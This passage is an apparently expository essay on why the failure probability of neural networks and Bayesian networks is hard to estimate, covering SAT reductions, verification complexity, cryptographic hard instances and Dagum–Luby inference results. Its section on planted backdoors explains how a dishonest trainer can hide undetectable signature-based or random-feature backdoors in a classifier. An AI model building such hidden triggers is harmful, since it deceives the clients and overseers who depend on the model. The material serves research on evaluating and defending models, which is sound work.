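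The reduction also works when p is always positive, provided p is much smaller for unsatisfiable formulas than for satisfiable ones. A language model that samples its output never has p = 0, because its softmax function, which turns final scores called logits into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, with a logit of 0 for the harmless one and 2By − B for the target. The target's logit is then B on satisfying inputs and −B on all others. With B = 2n, an unsatisfiable formula gives p ≈ e^(−2n), while a satisfiable one gives p of at least about 2^−n. At n = 20 these are 4.2×10^−18 and 9.5×10^−7, a ratio of 2.2×10^11. An estimator that is always within a factor of 400,000 returns at most 1.7×10^−12 in the unsatisfiable case and at least 2.4×10^−12 in the satisfiable one, so its estimate still shows whether the formula is satisfiable.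 The ratio grows as 3.7^n, and a larger B increases it further.

Estimating p to within an additive error also becomes hard once the tolerance is small enough. On uniform bits p is a multiple of 2^−n, so an estimate with additive error below 2^−(n+1) distinguishes p = 0 from every other value. This is consistent with Hoeffding's bound, which requires a number of runs polynomial in 1/ε. At n = 100, a tolerance of 2^−101 takes about thirty decimal places to write down, but the bound requires 1.2×10^61 runs, about 10^31 times the number of possible inputs. Additive estimation takes few runs when ε is 0.01 and remains practical at 10^−4. No known method has a running time that grows only with the number of digits in ε.

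Chakraborty and colleagues show that estimating p is hard even at much looser tolerances, and harder than satisfiability as far as anyone knows. Estimating p with a deterministic additive error of 2^(−n/2−2), which is 2.2×10^−16 at n = 100, is as hard as counting the solutions exactly. Suppose a formula on n variables has K solutions. They add one variable so that the count becomes K + 2^n, then join two copies of the new formula on separate variables, which squares the count to (K + 2^n)². Neighbouring squares of that size are more than 2^(n+1) apart, so an estimate of the squared count that is off by at most 2^(n−1) identifies the square. Taking its root and subtracting 2^n gives K exactly.

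Deciding whether the number of solutions is above any given value can be as hard as counting them exactly, because about n such decisions, arranged as a binary search, give the exact number. The parity algorithm avoids this difficulty because it may answer either way when the number lies between the two thresholds.

### Formulas that always have a solution

In the first reduction, relative error is hard because nobody can tell quickly whether a solution exists. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that it can remain hard even when a solution is easy to find. He studied monotone formulas, which contain no negations, and Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one unnegated variable. Setting every variable to true satisfies any monotone formula, and a satisfying setting for a Horn formula is easy to find if one exists. Counting the solutions exactly is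 nevertheless intractable, even when the clauses are very short and each variable appears only a few times, and for most of these restricted classes approximate counting is intractable as well.

Even coarse approximation can be hard for monotone formulas with two variables per clause. The clause (a or b) forbids setting both a and b to false, so deciding whether some satisfying setting has at least s false variables is the independent set problem for graphs, which is NP-hard. To build a new formula, we replace each variable with a group of k copies, and each clause (a or b) with the k² clauses that pair a copy of a with a copy of b. These clauses hold exactly when all copies of a are true or all copies of b are true. A group whose copies are all true therefore corresponds to a true variable, and each of the other 2^k − 1 settings of the group corresponds to a false one. Each satisfying setting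 of the old formula with s false variables becomes (2^k − 1)^s satisfying settings of the new one.

If the old formula has a satisfying setting with s false variables, the new count is at least (2^k − 1)^s. If it has no such setting, the count is at most 2^n × (2^k − 1)^(s−1). For n = 20 and k = 60, the new formula has 1,200 variables and the two counts differ by a factor of about 10^12, so an estimate within a factor of a million is enough to tell whether such a setting exists. If k grows as a power of n, estimating within a factor of 2^(N^0.99) is still hard for formulas with N variables, and any exponent below 1 works in place of 0.99. For comparison, always answering 2^(−N/2) without reading the formula gives an estimate within a factor of 2^(N/2), since p lies between 2^−N and 1.

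In these examples p is known to be positive, so knowing that a network can fail does not in general make its failure rate easy to approximate.

### Verifying ReLU networks and transformers

Researchers in formal verification met the same obstacle when asking whether any input in a given region makes a network's output satisfy a given condition, a question that doesn't involve probability. The *Reluplex* paper (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced a verification algorithm, uses nearly the same network of clause units to argue that this problem is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP.

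Their networks take real numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs, so the proof has to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. For each input x, it requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but this excludes nothing. At x = 0.5, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. If every input is 0.5, the three literals of each clause sum to 1.5 and the network accepts, whether or not the formula has a solution. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) reported that the discretisation was flawed and repaired it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) restricts each input to 0 or 1 with a single ReLU unit, by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at those two values. It uses this condition to turn formulas of different sizes into 96 benchmark networks for verification tools.

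Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. A witness must be short enough to check quickly, and nobody had shown that a failing input needs only a moderate number of digits. They instead used a list of which ReLU units are active as the witness. Once that list is fixed, every unit computes a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input, if one exists, in polynomial time. A network with at most k ReLU units has at most 2^k such lists, so verification takes polynomial time when k is bounded. If there are no ReLU units, a single linear program is enough, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains.

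Verification stays hard under most other restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study extremely narrow deep networks. They encode a true/false setting as one real number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so that (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. The gap between the two digits lets a continuous function read them off one at a time. They use this encoding to prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with four units per layer and a single real input between 0 and 1. With one unit per layer it takes polynomial time, and widths two and three are open. If the input must be one of the encoded settings, three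 units per layer are enough for NP-completeness, and counting the inputs on which the output is zero is then as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

Verification results apply to p when D gives every input positive probability, as with uniform bits or sequences of tokens. They may not apply when D is continuous, because a network can fail only at isolated points that have total probability 0.

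For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the difficulty depends on how much one idealizes the model. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any input text. They consider encoders, which read a text and return one verdict, but their lower bounds also hold for models that combine an encoder with a decoder. If the transformer computes with exact numbers, puts all its attention on the highest-scoring positions and has rich enough position information, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If D gives every text positive probability, a relative estimator for these transformers would solve this problem, so none can exist. Random sampling still gives its additive guarantee for them.

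Real models limit the length of their input and store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that with a length limit, satisfiability is NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself. If running time is measured against the number of digits in the limit, satisfiability is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. Fixed-width arithmetic makes satisfiability decidable even without a length limit, but it remains NEXPTIME-hard if the position information can be arbitrary. The NP-complete case is the relevant one for a model with a fixed context window.

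### Proving that p is positive and proving that it is zero

One run on a failing input proves that a network can fail, but there is probably no equally short proof, in general, that a network never fails. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check, and unsatisfiability is one of the hardest problems in it. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. Some questions about neural networks are also coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows this for several questions about whether a ReLU network's output stays stable when its input changes, and Bournez and colleagues show it for the question of whether a narrow network outputs zero on every input.

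Some formulas have short proofs of unsatisfiability. If a formula contains all eight three-literal clauses over the variables a, b and c, checking the eight assignments to those variables proves it unsatisfiable, even if it has a million other variables. Verification tools can likewise prove for some networks that no input in a given region causes a failure.

A failing input also gives little information about the size of p. If the network's input is 100 uniform random bits, one failing input shows only that p is at least 2^−100, which rules out an estimate of 0 but not one of 10^−20.

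### Networks that are hard on average

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Chakraborty and colleagues report that approximate counters built on satisfiability solvers handle formulas with almost a million variables. They call for more research into why these counters do so much better in practice than the worst case suggests.

Cryptography provides networks that are hard in the typical case as well. One example uses a pseudorandom generator G that expands an n-bit seed into 2n bits. No polynomial-time test can tell G's output on a random seed from a truly random string noticeably better than by guessing. The network reads an n-bit input x, computes G(x), and outputs 1 if the result matches a string s stored in its weights. ReLU units can do this because, on bits, "not a" is 1 − a and "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1).

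The builder can choose s by picking a random seed x₀ and storing G(x₀), in which case the network fires on x₀ and p is at least 2^−n. Or the builder can store 2n truly random bits. G has at most 2^n different outputs among 2^(2n) possible strings, so a random s is almost never one of them, and p is almost always 0. At n = 128, the chance that a random s is an output of G is at most 2^−128, or about 3×10^−39.

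A fast estimator that met a relative guarantee with δ = 0.05 on these networks would return 0 on at least about 95% of those with random strings and on at most 5% of those with generated ones. It would therefore distinguish G's output from random bits, which by assumption no fast test can do. So any fast estimator that returns 0 on 95% of the networks that never fire also returns 0 on about 95% of those that do. This holds for typical networks in the family, even when the estimator reads every weight. The string s is visible, like the pattern in the earlier 27-bit example, but here it doesn't reveal which input, if any, leads to it.

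The argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as does nearly all of modern cryptography. It also concerns failure probabilities around 2^−n, which are far too small to matter at n = 128 if users' inputs are random. Shortening the seed raises p, but it also makes the network easier to search. With a 30-bit seed, p is at least 9.3×10^−10 in the first case, and about a billion runs, one for each seed, determine whether any input fires. If no attack on the generator is much faster than trying its seeds, a white-box estimator on these networks saves little over the 1/p queries that a black-box estimator needs. This extends the black-box lower bound to methods that read the weights, but requires a stronger assumption.

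This does not show that gradient descent produces such a network on its own, but a person could build one on purpose and attach it to a useful model.

### Planted backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) studies how a company that trains a classifier for a client could hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. For example, a bank might outsource its loan classifier to a dishonest trainer, who then sells applicants small changes to their profiles that guarantee approval, such as new last digits in the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. Backdoored inputs must therefore have a vanishing probability under the client's distribution, since otherwise ordinary testing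 would reveal them.

One construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which signing a message requires a secret key but checking the signature requires only a public key. The altered model reads every input as a message followed by a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs whatever the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the two models differ, even with the complete code, so somebody who can only query the model cannot distinguish it from the original.

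Because the construction doesn't hide the signature check, a reader of the code can still see that there is a backdoor and may even know p. Suppose each message has exactly one valid 256-bit signature, inputs are uniform random strings, and failure means the backdoor fires. Then p is exactly 2^−256, although nobody without the key can find a failing input. The signature backdoor therefore makes it hard to find a failing input but not to estimate p, whereas the pseudorandom network makes both hard.

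The stronger result concerns detectors that see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers two restricted training methods that draw a layer of random features and then fit a linear classifier on top. One uses cosine activations (random Fourier features) and the other a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Telling the tampered features from honest ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, which are lattice problems for the cosine networks and a problem related to finding planted cliques in random graphs for the ReLU networks. However, anyone who sees one backdoored input can learn the key, because adding the same vector to any input activates the backdoor.

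Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive the many steps of gradient descent that modern networks go through after random initialization. Their signature backdoor can survive further training, since they show how to rewrite any network so that gradient steps leave it unchanged. They also leave open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to someone who reads the weights and impossible to copy from examples.

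Because the backdoor is undetectable, an efficient estimator of p must return nearly the same distribution of answers on a clean classifier and a backdoored one. If the two failure probabilities under D differ by more than the square of the promised error factor, the estimator cannot be accurate on both. But the constructions do not establish such a difference for the failures developers usually measure, so they are weaker evidence about relative error than the generator argument. They illustrate distribution shift more clearly, since the model misbehaves on almost all of the attacker's inputs and the client cannot sample such inputs without the key.

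Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client can defend against a backdoor without detection or estimation by averaging the classifier's output over random noise added to each input. Inputs closer together than the noise level then get nearly the same answer. The defence works if the client knows an upper limit on how far the attacker will move an input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a backdoor that needs a larger change.

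## Dagum and Luby's results for Bayesian networks

Researchers had the same problem around 1990 with Bayesian networks, which they were using to build systems for medical diagnosis. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities in these networks is NP-hard even if only the additive error must be small. In 1997 they identified a class of networks for which a fast algorithm guarantees a small relative error, but neural networks fall outside that class.

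### A network with four nodes

A Bayesian network describes a joint probability distribution with a graph whose nodes are random variables. Arrows run from parents to children and never form a cycle. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The course notes *Bayesian Networks* use the standard classroom example, in which cloudiness affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and these two affect whether the pavement is wet. Suppose the tables are as follows.

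| Node | Condition | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | none | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on | cloudy / clear | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Rain | cloudy / clear | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Wet pavement | sprinkler and rain / only one of them / neither | 0.99 / 0.9 / 0.01 |

The probability of a complete assignment is the product of the matching table entries. For example, the probability of clouds, rain, wet pavement and no sprinkler is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. To sample from the network by forward sampling, one draws cloudiness first, then the sprinkler and the rain, and then the pavement, each from its table.

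Observed values are called evidence. If the pavement is wet, the probability of rain is Pr[rain and wet] / Pr[wet] = 0.458 / 0.650, or about 0.70.

Cooper's 1990 reduction encodes a 3-SAT formula as a Bayesian network. Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2, and each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when at least one of its literals is true. A chain of "and" nodes combines the clauses into a node Y, which represents the whole formula. Pr[Y is true] is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast algorithm for exact probabilities in every Bayesian network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

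### Approximation with and without evidence

For additive error, approximate inference is NP-hard only when the query involves evidence. Summaries of the 1993 paper often omit this condition. Lee (2011), in *Learning Problems in Real Applications & Approximate Inference*, distinguishes the cases.

Without evidence, estimating a probability in a Bayesian network is like estimating a neural network's output probability. Forward sampling achieves a small additive error with little computation, but finding an estimate with bounded relative error is NP-hard, because such an estimate would reveal whether Pr[Y is true] is zero.

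It is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability given evidence in a Bayesian network to within any additive error below 1/2. This result can't extend to errors of 1/2 or more, because the answer 0.5 is always within 1/2 of the true probability and takes no computation.

Evidence affects the difficulty of inference only when an approximate answer is good enough. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that deciding whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is complete for the class PP with or without evidence. PP contains the yes/no problems that some fast randomized algorithm answers correctly with probability above one half, however slightly.

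The proof of the 1993 result uses Cooper's network with "Y is true" as the evidence. Suppose a fast algorithm estimates every conditional probability to within 0.49. We use it to estimate the probability that the formula's first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the variable is true in every solution, this probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 0.51. If the variable is false in every solution, the probability is 0 and the estimate is at most 0.49. We therefore set the variable to true if the estimate is above one half and to false otherwise. When solutions of both kinds exist, the estimate can be above or below one half, but at least one solution agrees with either choice.

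We then fix the variable and move on to the next, as in the earlier search with a relative estimator. After n calls, the chosen values satisfy the formula if it has a solution. If it has none, the evidence has probability zero and the algorithm may return anything, but we can detect this case by checking the final values against the formula.

The earlier formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) has two solutions, one in which only a and c are true and one in which only b is true. Given the formula, a is true with probability 1/2, so the algorithm can return anything from 0.01 to 0.99. If it returns 0.3, we set a to false. Now b must be true, so the next estimate is at least 0.51, and after that c must be false, so the last estimate is at most 0.49. After three calls, we have found the solution in which only b is true.

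As before, a fast randomized algorithm would imply NP ⊆ RP. Y is the only evidence node, which agrees with the statement by Dagum and Luby (1997) in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that one evidence node is enough for hardness.

The problem remains hard even when the evidence is always possible. A variation on the proof establishes this with only one call. It adds a coin flip z and ten more coin flips. The evidence is now that either z is true and the formula holds, or z is false and all the other variables, including the ten new ones, are true. Exactly one setting meets the second condition, so the evidence is always possible. Each solution of the formula contributes 2^10 = 1,024 settings in which z is true. The probability of z given the evidence is therefore 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1,024/1,025 if it has one. An estimate within 0.49 of this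 probability is at most 0.49 in the first case and at least 0.509 in the second.

Adding continuous variables makes inference hard even on very simple graphs. In a polytree, at most one path connects any two nodes, and exact inference takes linear time if all the variables are discrete. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows that polytrees that mix true/false variables with normally distributed ones have the same barrier at an additive error of 0.5. Its proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a given list add up to a given target.

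### Harm given a rare trigger

The hardness arises because a conditional probability is a quotient of two possibly tiny numbers. Pradhan and Dagum point out in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013, first published in 1996) that additive estimates of the numerator and denominator do not in general determine the quotient with any kind of accuracy, whereas relative estimates do. If both estimates have a relative error of at most 5%, the quotient is at most 9.5% too low or 10.5% too high, by a formula in Cheng and Druzdzel's *Confidence Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013).

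Developers face the same problem when they ask how likely a model is to cause harm given a rare trigger. Suppose one input in 10^8 contains the trigger. Rejection sampling draws inputs from D and keeps only those with the trigger. Estimating the probability of harm to within an additive error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 inputs with the trigger, or about 1.85×10^10 draws.

If the trigger is a phrase that they can insert into otherwise ordinary inputs, they can sample from the conditional distribution directly and need only the 185 runs. This works for conditions they control, but not for conditions on what the network computes, such as "a monitor flags the output" or "the model's internal state matches this pattern". Such conditions can be easy to check but hard to satisfy, as with Boolean formulas. Since ReLU networks can compute any Boolean formula, it is also NP-hard to estimate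 such conditional probabilities for neural networks to within 0.49.

Rejection sampling remains practical for triggers whose probability is above some floor, because the expected number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/Pr[E]. The problem is hard when the trigger's probability shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

### The local variance bound

In the hardness proof, the tables for the clauses and for Y contain only zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby's 1997 paper shows that approximation becomes easy for networks without such extreme entries. Huggins gives the condition in a general form. For each value of each node, let u and l be the largest and smallest probabilities that the table gives that value as the parents vary. The local variance bound is the largest ratio u/l in the network.

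In the example, this ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the sprinkler being on, 4 for rain and 0.99/0.01 = 99 for wet pavement, so the local variance bound is 99. If the pavement could never be wet without rain or the sprinkler, l would be 0 and the bound would be infinite. Small probabilities don't by themselves make the ratio large. For example, a node whose probability of being true stays between 10^−9 and 2×10^−9, whatever its parents' values, has a ratio of only 2. A family of networks counts as free of extreme probabilities if the local variance bound grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

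Dagum and Luby's bounded-variance algorithm modifies an older method called likelihood weighting. Suppose the evidence is wet pavement. Likelihood weighting draws cloudiness, sprinkler and rain from their probability tables but sets the pavement to wet. It weights each run by the probability of wet pavement given the values drawn, such as 0.9 for rain alone and 0.01 for neither rain nor sprinkler. The average weight estimates Pr[wet]. To estimate Pr[rain and wet], the method adds up the weights of only those runs in which it rained. If rain had a probability of 10^−9, practically no run would count toward this estimate.

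The bounded-variance algorithm also fixes the queried variable. It sets rain to true and multiplies the weight by the probability of rain given the cloudiness drawn, so every run has a nonzero weight. It then divides each weight by the largest value the weight could take, which is the product of the u values of the fixed nodes, to get a score between 0 and 1. It applies the earlier stopping rule for counting failures to these scores, running until they add up to a target of about 64 for r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The estimate is the average score times the same product of u values. The algorithm does this once for the evidence alone and once for the evidence together with the queried value, then divides the second estimate by the first.

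In the example, the two stages take about 97 and 110 runs, but the guaranteed upper limit is much higher. Every scaled score is at least the product of the ratios l/u over the fixed nodes. If k nodes are fixed and the local variance bound is Γ, this product is at least 1/Γ^k, so the algorithm stops after at most about 64 × Γ^k runs.

The probability of the evidence does not appear in this limit. Suppose there are ten evidence nodes, and each observed value has a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 whatever its parents' values. The evidence then has a probability of at most about 10^−17, and rejection sampling would need at least about 10^17 draws on average to see it once. The bounded-variance algorithm estimates that probability in at most about 65,000 runs (2^10 × 64).

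With a hundred such nodes, however, the limit is 8×10^31 runs. The running time is guaranteed to be polynomial only if the number of evidence and query nodes stays fixed as the network grows.

This restriction cannot simply be dropped. Suppose we attach 2n evidence nodes to each clause of a formula on n variables. Each node is true with probability 2/3 if its clause holds and 1/3 if it does not, so every ratio is 2 and nothing in the network is deterministic. If we observe that all the evidence nodes are true, an assignment that breaks a clause has at most 2^(−2n) times the weight of a solution. There are at most 2^n such assignments, so if the formula has a solution, together they have at most 2^(−n) times the weight of a single solution, or about one millionth for n = 20. Conditioning on the evidence is then almost the same as conditioning on the formula, and the search with n calls works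 as before.

Pradhan and Dagum tested the bounded-variance algorithm on a medical network with 146 nodes that was small enough to solve exactly. They generated 65 cases with between 1 and 91 observations each. In over a tenth of the cases, the evidence had a probability of about 10^−8 or less. They set a target relative error of 5% with δ = 0.05 and capped each case at 50,000 iterations. The mean relative error was 2.1% for the bounded-variance algorithm and 30% for likelihood weighting. The bounded-variance algorithm can generate two samples per iteration, so it used more samples, about 80,600 on average. Even with 100,000 samples, likelihood weighting had a mean error of 16.7%.

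The bounded-variance algorithm missed the 5% tolerance in 11% of cases, but in all except one of these it had completed less than 30% of the runs its stopping rule required. A user would therefore have known not to trust those results, whereas likelihood weighting gives no such warning.

Cheng and Druzdzel tested the method on much larger networks and found that it usually needed a prohibitive number of samples when there were many observations and the evidence was very improbable. They blame likelihood weighting, which draws the unobserved variables from their tables without regard to the evidence, so most samples are scenarios in which the evidence is very unlikely. Their own algorithm gradually learns a better sampling distribution. Its stopping rule needs the largest possible weight, which is NP-hard to compute, so they use the largest weight seen so far instead. This worked well in their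 tests, but the stated confidence is no longer proven.

Dagum and Luby also derived a deterministic version of their algorithm using pseudorandom generators. It takes time 2^((log n)^d), where d grows linearly with the depth of the network. For a fixed depth, this is subexponential but far from practical.

*Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) cites the 1997 result as a tractable case outside the usual one, networks of bounded treewidth, whose graphs are close to trees. The result does not extend to finding the single most probable assignment. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi prove in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding it is NP-hard, even approximately, when all the probabilities are bounded away from 0.

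### The dependence value and factors of at least one half

Dagum and Chavez had earlier found a smaller tractable class. They assign each node the larger of u/l and (1−l)/(1−u) over the values of its unobserved parents, or 1 if it has none. The dependence value is the product of these numbers. In the example it is 5 × 4 × 99 = 1,980, and observing the cloudiness reduces it to 99, because the sprinkler and the rain then have no unobserved parents. More evidence therefore helps this method but hurts likelihood weighting.

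The drawback of the dependence value is that it multiplies the ratios of all nodes, not only those of the evidence and query nodes. In a network of a hundred nodes with a ratio of 2 each, the local variance bound is 2 but the dependence value is 2^100. The running time grows as the fourth power of the dependence value, so it is polynomial only if nearly all nodes depend only weakly on their parents.

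Dagum and Chavez's algorithm uses a random walk to sample from the distribution given the evidence. At each step it either does nothing or picks an unobserved node at random and redraws it given the current values of the others. After enough steps, the state is approximately a sample from that distribution. Dagum and Luby's 1997 algorithm draws independent weighted samples instead, although Huggins describes it as a random-walk method.

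Once such samples are available, small probabilities no longer require many of them. Suppose we want the probability that the sprinkler is on and the pavement is dry. We sample the other two variables given this evidence and find that the sky is clear in 93.6% of the samples. We fix it to clear, sample again, and find no rain in 97.6%. The probability of the complete assignment (clear, sprinkler, no rain, dry) comes straight from the tables, as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02. The answer is

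0.02 / (0.936 × 0.976) ≈ 0.0219.

At each step we fix the more common value, so every factor we estimate by sampling is at least one half. The only factor that can be tiny is a product of table entries, which we know exactly. To get a conditional probability, the algorithm estimates the numerator and denominator separately in this way, then divides.

Dagum and Chavez also show that exact inference remains NP-hard even when the tables are restricted so that the network's probabilities are easy to approximate. They attach to each clause of a 3-SAT formula a node that is true with probability 1/(1+ε) if the clause holds and ε/(1+ε) if it does not. As ε approaches 1, the node depends less on the clause, and the dependence value approaches 1. The probability that all the clause nodes are true still depends on how many assignments break no clause, one clause, two clauses and so on. Computing it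 exactly for enough different values of ε gives a system of linear equations whose solution includes the number of satisfying assignments.

### Neural networks as Bayesian networks

A feed-forward neural network is a Bayesian network. The input variables are the nodes without parents, and their distribution is D. If the inputs depend on each other, as words in a text do, arrows between the input nodes can represent this. Every later unit is a node whose parents are the units that feed into it. The parents determine its value, so its conditional probability table contains only zeros and ones. The local variance bound is therefore infinite, and Dagum and Luby's positive result does not apply.

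Their algorithm still runs on such a network, but it does no better than plain sampling. To estimate the failure probability p, it fixes the output node to "failure" and weights each run by the probability of failure given the sampled input. That weight is 1 if the network fails on the input and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm simply counts failures until it reaches about 64, which takes about 64/p runs. Huggins concludes more generally that determinism is "the enemy", since inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random.

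Conditioning on inputs remains easy. If the inputs are independent and the evidence fixes some of them, every run has the same weight, and the developers can draw the remaining inputs at random. The difficulty arises when they condition on something further along in the network.

### Sampling tokens at a temperature

Language models usually pick each token at random, with probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature setting. This means the output nodes are no longer deterministic. The 1997 theorem is not about language models, so what follows is inference from its formulas.

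Suppose a model chooses between a harmless token and a harmful one, and the harmful token's logit minus the harmless token's ranges from −20 to 20 depending on the prompt. At temperature T, the harmful token's largest probability is then e^(20/T) times its smallest. This ratio is about 2.4×10^17 at T = 0.5, 4.9×10^8 at T = 1, and 22,000 at T = 2. It falls to 7.4 at T = 10, but the model would then often choose tokens almost at random. A useful model has to give some tokens a probability near 1 in one context and near 0 in another, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

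Sampling therefore does not remove the worst-case hardness. The two-token network built earlier from a formula on n variables has a ratio of e^(2n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. The theorem would apply only if the range of the logits divided by T grew no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

For particular models and prompts, though, estimation by sampling can take far fewer runs, because developers can average the exact probabilities that the softmax function gives the harmful token on each prompt instead of drawing tokens and counting failures. Suppose the probability lies between 10^−9 and 10^−7 on every prompt. The bounded-variance algorithm then needs at most about 6,400 runs for r = 0.5, while counting failures takes at least 6.4×10^8. The guarantee depends on knowing that no prompt gives the token a probability above 10^−7, and sampling alone cannot establish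 that. If one prompt in a million gave the token a probability near 1, that prompt would account for nearly all of p, and a sample of 6,400 would almost certainly miss it.

The saving shrinks for long outputs. If a failure means producing one particular string of ten tokens, all ten are fixed nodes, and a ratio of 1,000 for each allows a ratio of 10^30 for the string. If a failure means that a judge model answers "yes" under greedy decoding, the judge's verdict is again a deterministic node, even if the first model sampled its tokens at random. Using the judge's probability of "yes" as a graded score makes the final node random again, but this estimates the average score, which can differ from the rate of greedy "yes" verdicts.

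## Cases where relative error can be guaranteed cheaply

As with Dagum and Luby's Bayesian networks without extreme probabilities, fast algorithms can guarantee a small relative error for the chance that an input contains at least one of several known patterns, the chance that a single threshold neuron fires, and the volume of a convex body. All three quantities can be far too small for plain sampling to detect.

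### Approximation schemes

According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) is an algorithm that can reach any relative error r with any confidence 1 − δ, in time polynomial in 1/r, ln(1/δ) and the size of the problem's description. A deterministic scheme reaches any relative error r with certainty, in time polynomial in 1/r and the size of the description.

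The definition allows no extra time for a small p, so plain sampling does not qualify, because 1/p can grow exponentially with the size of the description. A tiny p can still be easy to compute, as in the earlier example with a 27-bit trigger pattern, where reading the weights is enough to find p exactly.

An FPRAS requires a quick way to tell whether p is above zero, but Roth's monotone formulas show that such a test is not sufficient.

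### A union of known trigger patterns

Suppose developers have a list of k trigger patterns, each fixing some of the input bits, and want to know the probability p that a random input matches at least one of them. Such a list is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of several "and"s. Computing p exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula.

Each pattern's own probability is easy to compute, but their sum S counts an input twice if it contains two patterns. All we know at first is that p lies between S/k and S. Karp and Luby found a way to correct for the overlap in 1983. Dworkin, Kearns and Xia (2014), in *Efficient Inference for Complex Queries on Complex Distributions*, describe a version with these steps:

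1. Pick one of the patterns at random, with probability proportional to its own probability.
2. Draw an input that contains this pattern, by fixing the pattern's bits and drawing the others as usual.
3. Count the draw only if the input contains no pattern that comes earlier in the list.
4. After many draws, multiply the share that counted by S.

For three fair bits a, b and c, the patterns "a and b are 1" and "b and c are 1" each have probability 1/4, so S = 1/2. Draws from the first pattern always count, and draws from the second count only when a is 0, which is half of the time. The share that counts is therefore 3/4, which gives a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This is correct because three of the eight inputs (110, 111 and 011) match at least one pattern.

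In general, an input x that contains at least one pattern counts only when the method picked the earliest pattern in x. If that pattern has probability w, the method picks it with probability w/S and then draws x with probability Pr[x]/w, so x is drawn and counted with probability Pr[x]/S. Summing over all such inputs gives p/S, so the fraction of samples that count, multiplied by S, estimates p.

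Since p is at least S/k, the share is at least 1/k however small p is. The zero-one estimator theorem then gives a sufficient number of draws,

N = 4k ln(2/δ) / r².

With 50 patterns that each fix 30 random bits, S is 50 × 2^−30, or about 4.7×10^−8. For r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 74,000 samples. If the patterns hardly overlap, p is close to S, and plain sampling would need about 3.2×10^10 samples for the same guarantee. Dworkin and colleagues use a constant of 3 instead of 4 in the formula for N, which lowers N to about 55,000.

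When patterns seldom occur together, nearly every draw counts, so 55,000 draws are more than needed. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, stop after a fixed number of counted draws, much like the stopping rule for failures. Their formula gives 752 counted draws at these settings. Reaching that number takes about 752 draws in total if the patterns hardly overlap and an average of 37,600 if all fifty are the same. With a 5% tolerance, their program handled 100,000 patterns on 100,000 variables in 12 seconds, while an older algorithm by Karp, Luby and Madras took five and a half hours. With 100 million of each, their program took 6.4 hours.

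The method doesn't guarantee small relative error for 1 − p, the probability that an input contains none of the patterns. If p is 0.999999, an estimate within 10% of p is consistent with any value of 1 − p from 0 to about 0.1. In a 3-SAT formula, each clause rules out one pattern, and the solutions are the inputs that contain none of these patterns. Karp and Luby's method can therefore estimate the probability that a random input violates the formula, but it can't determine whether every input does. An additive error bound for p, by contrast, also holds for 1 − p.

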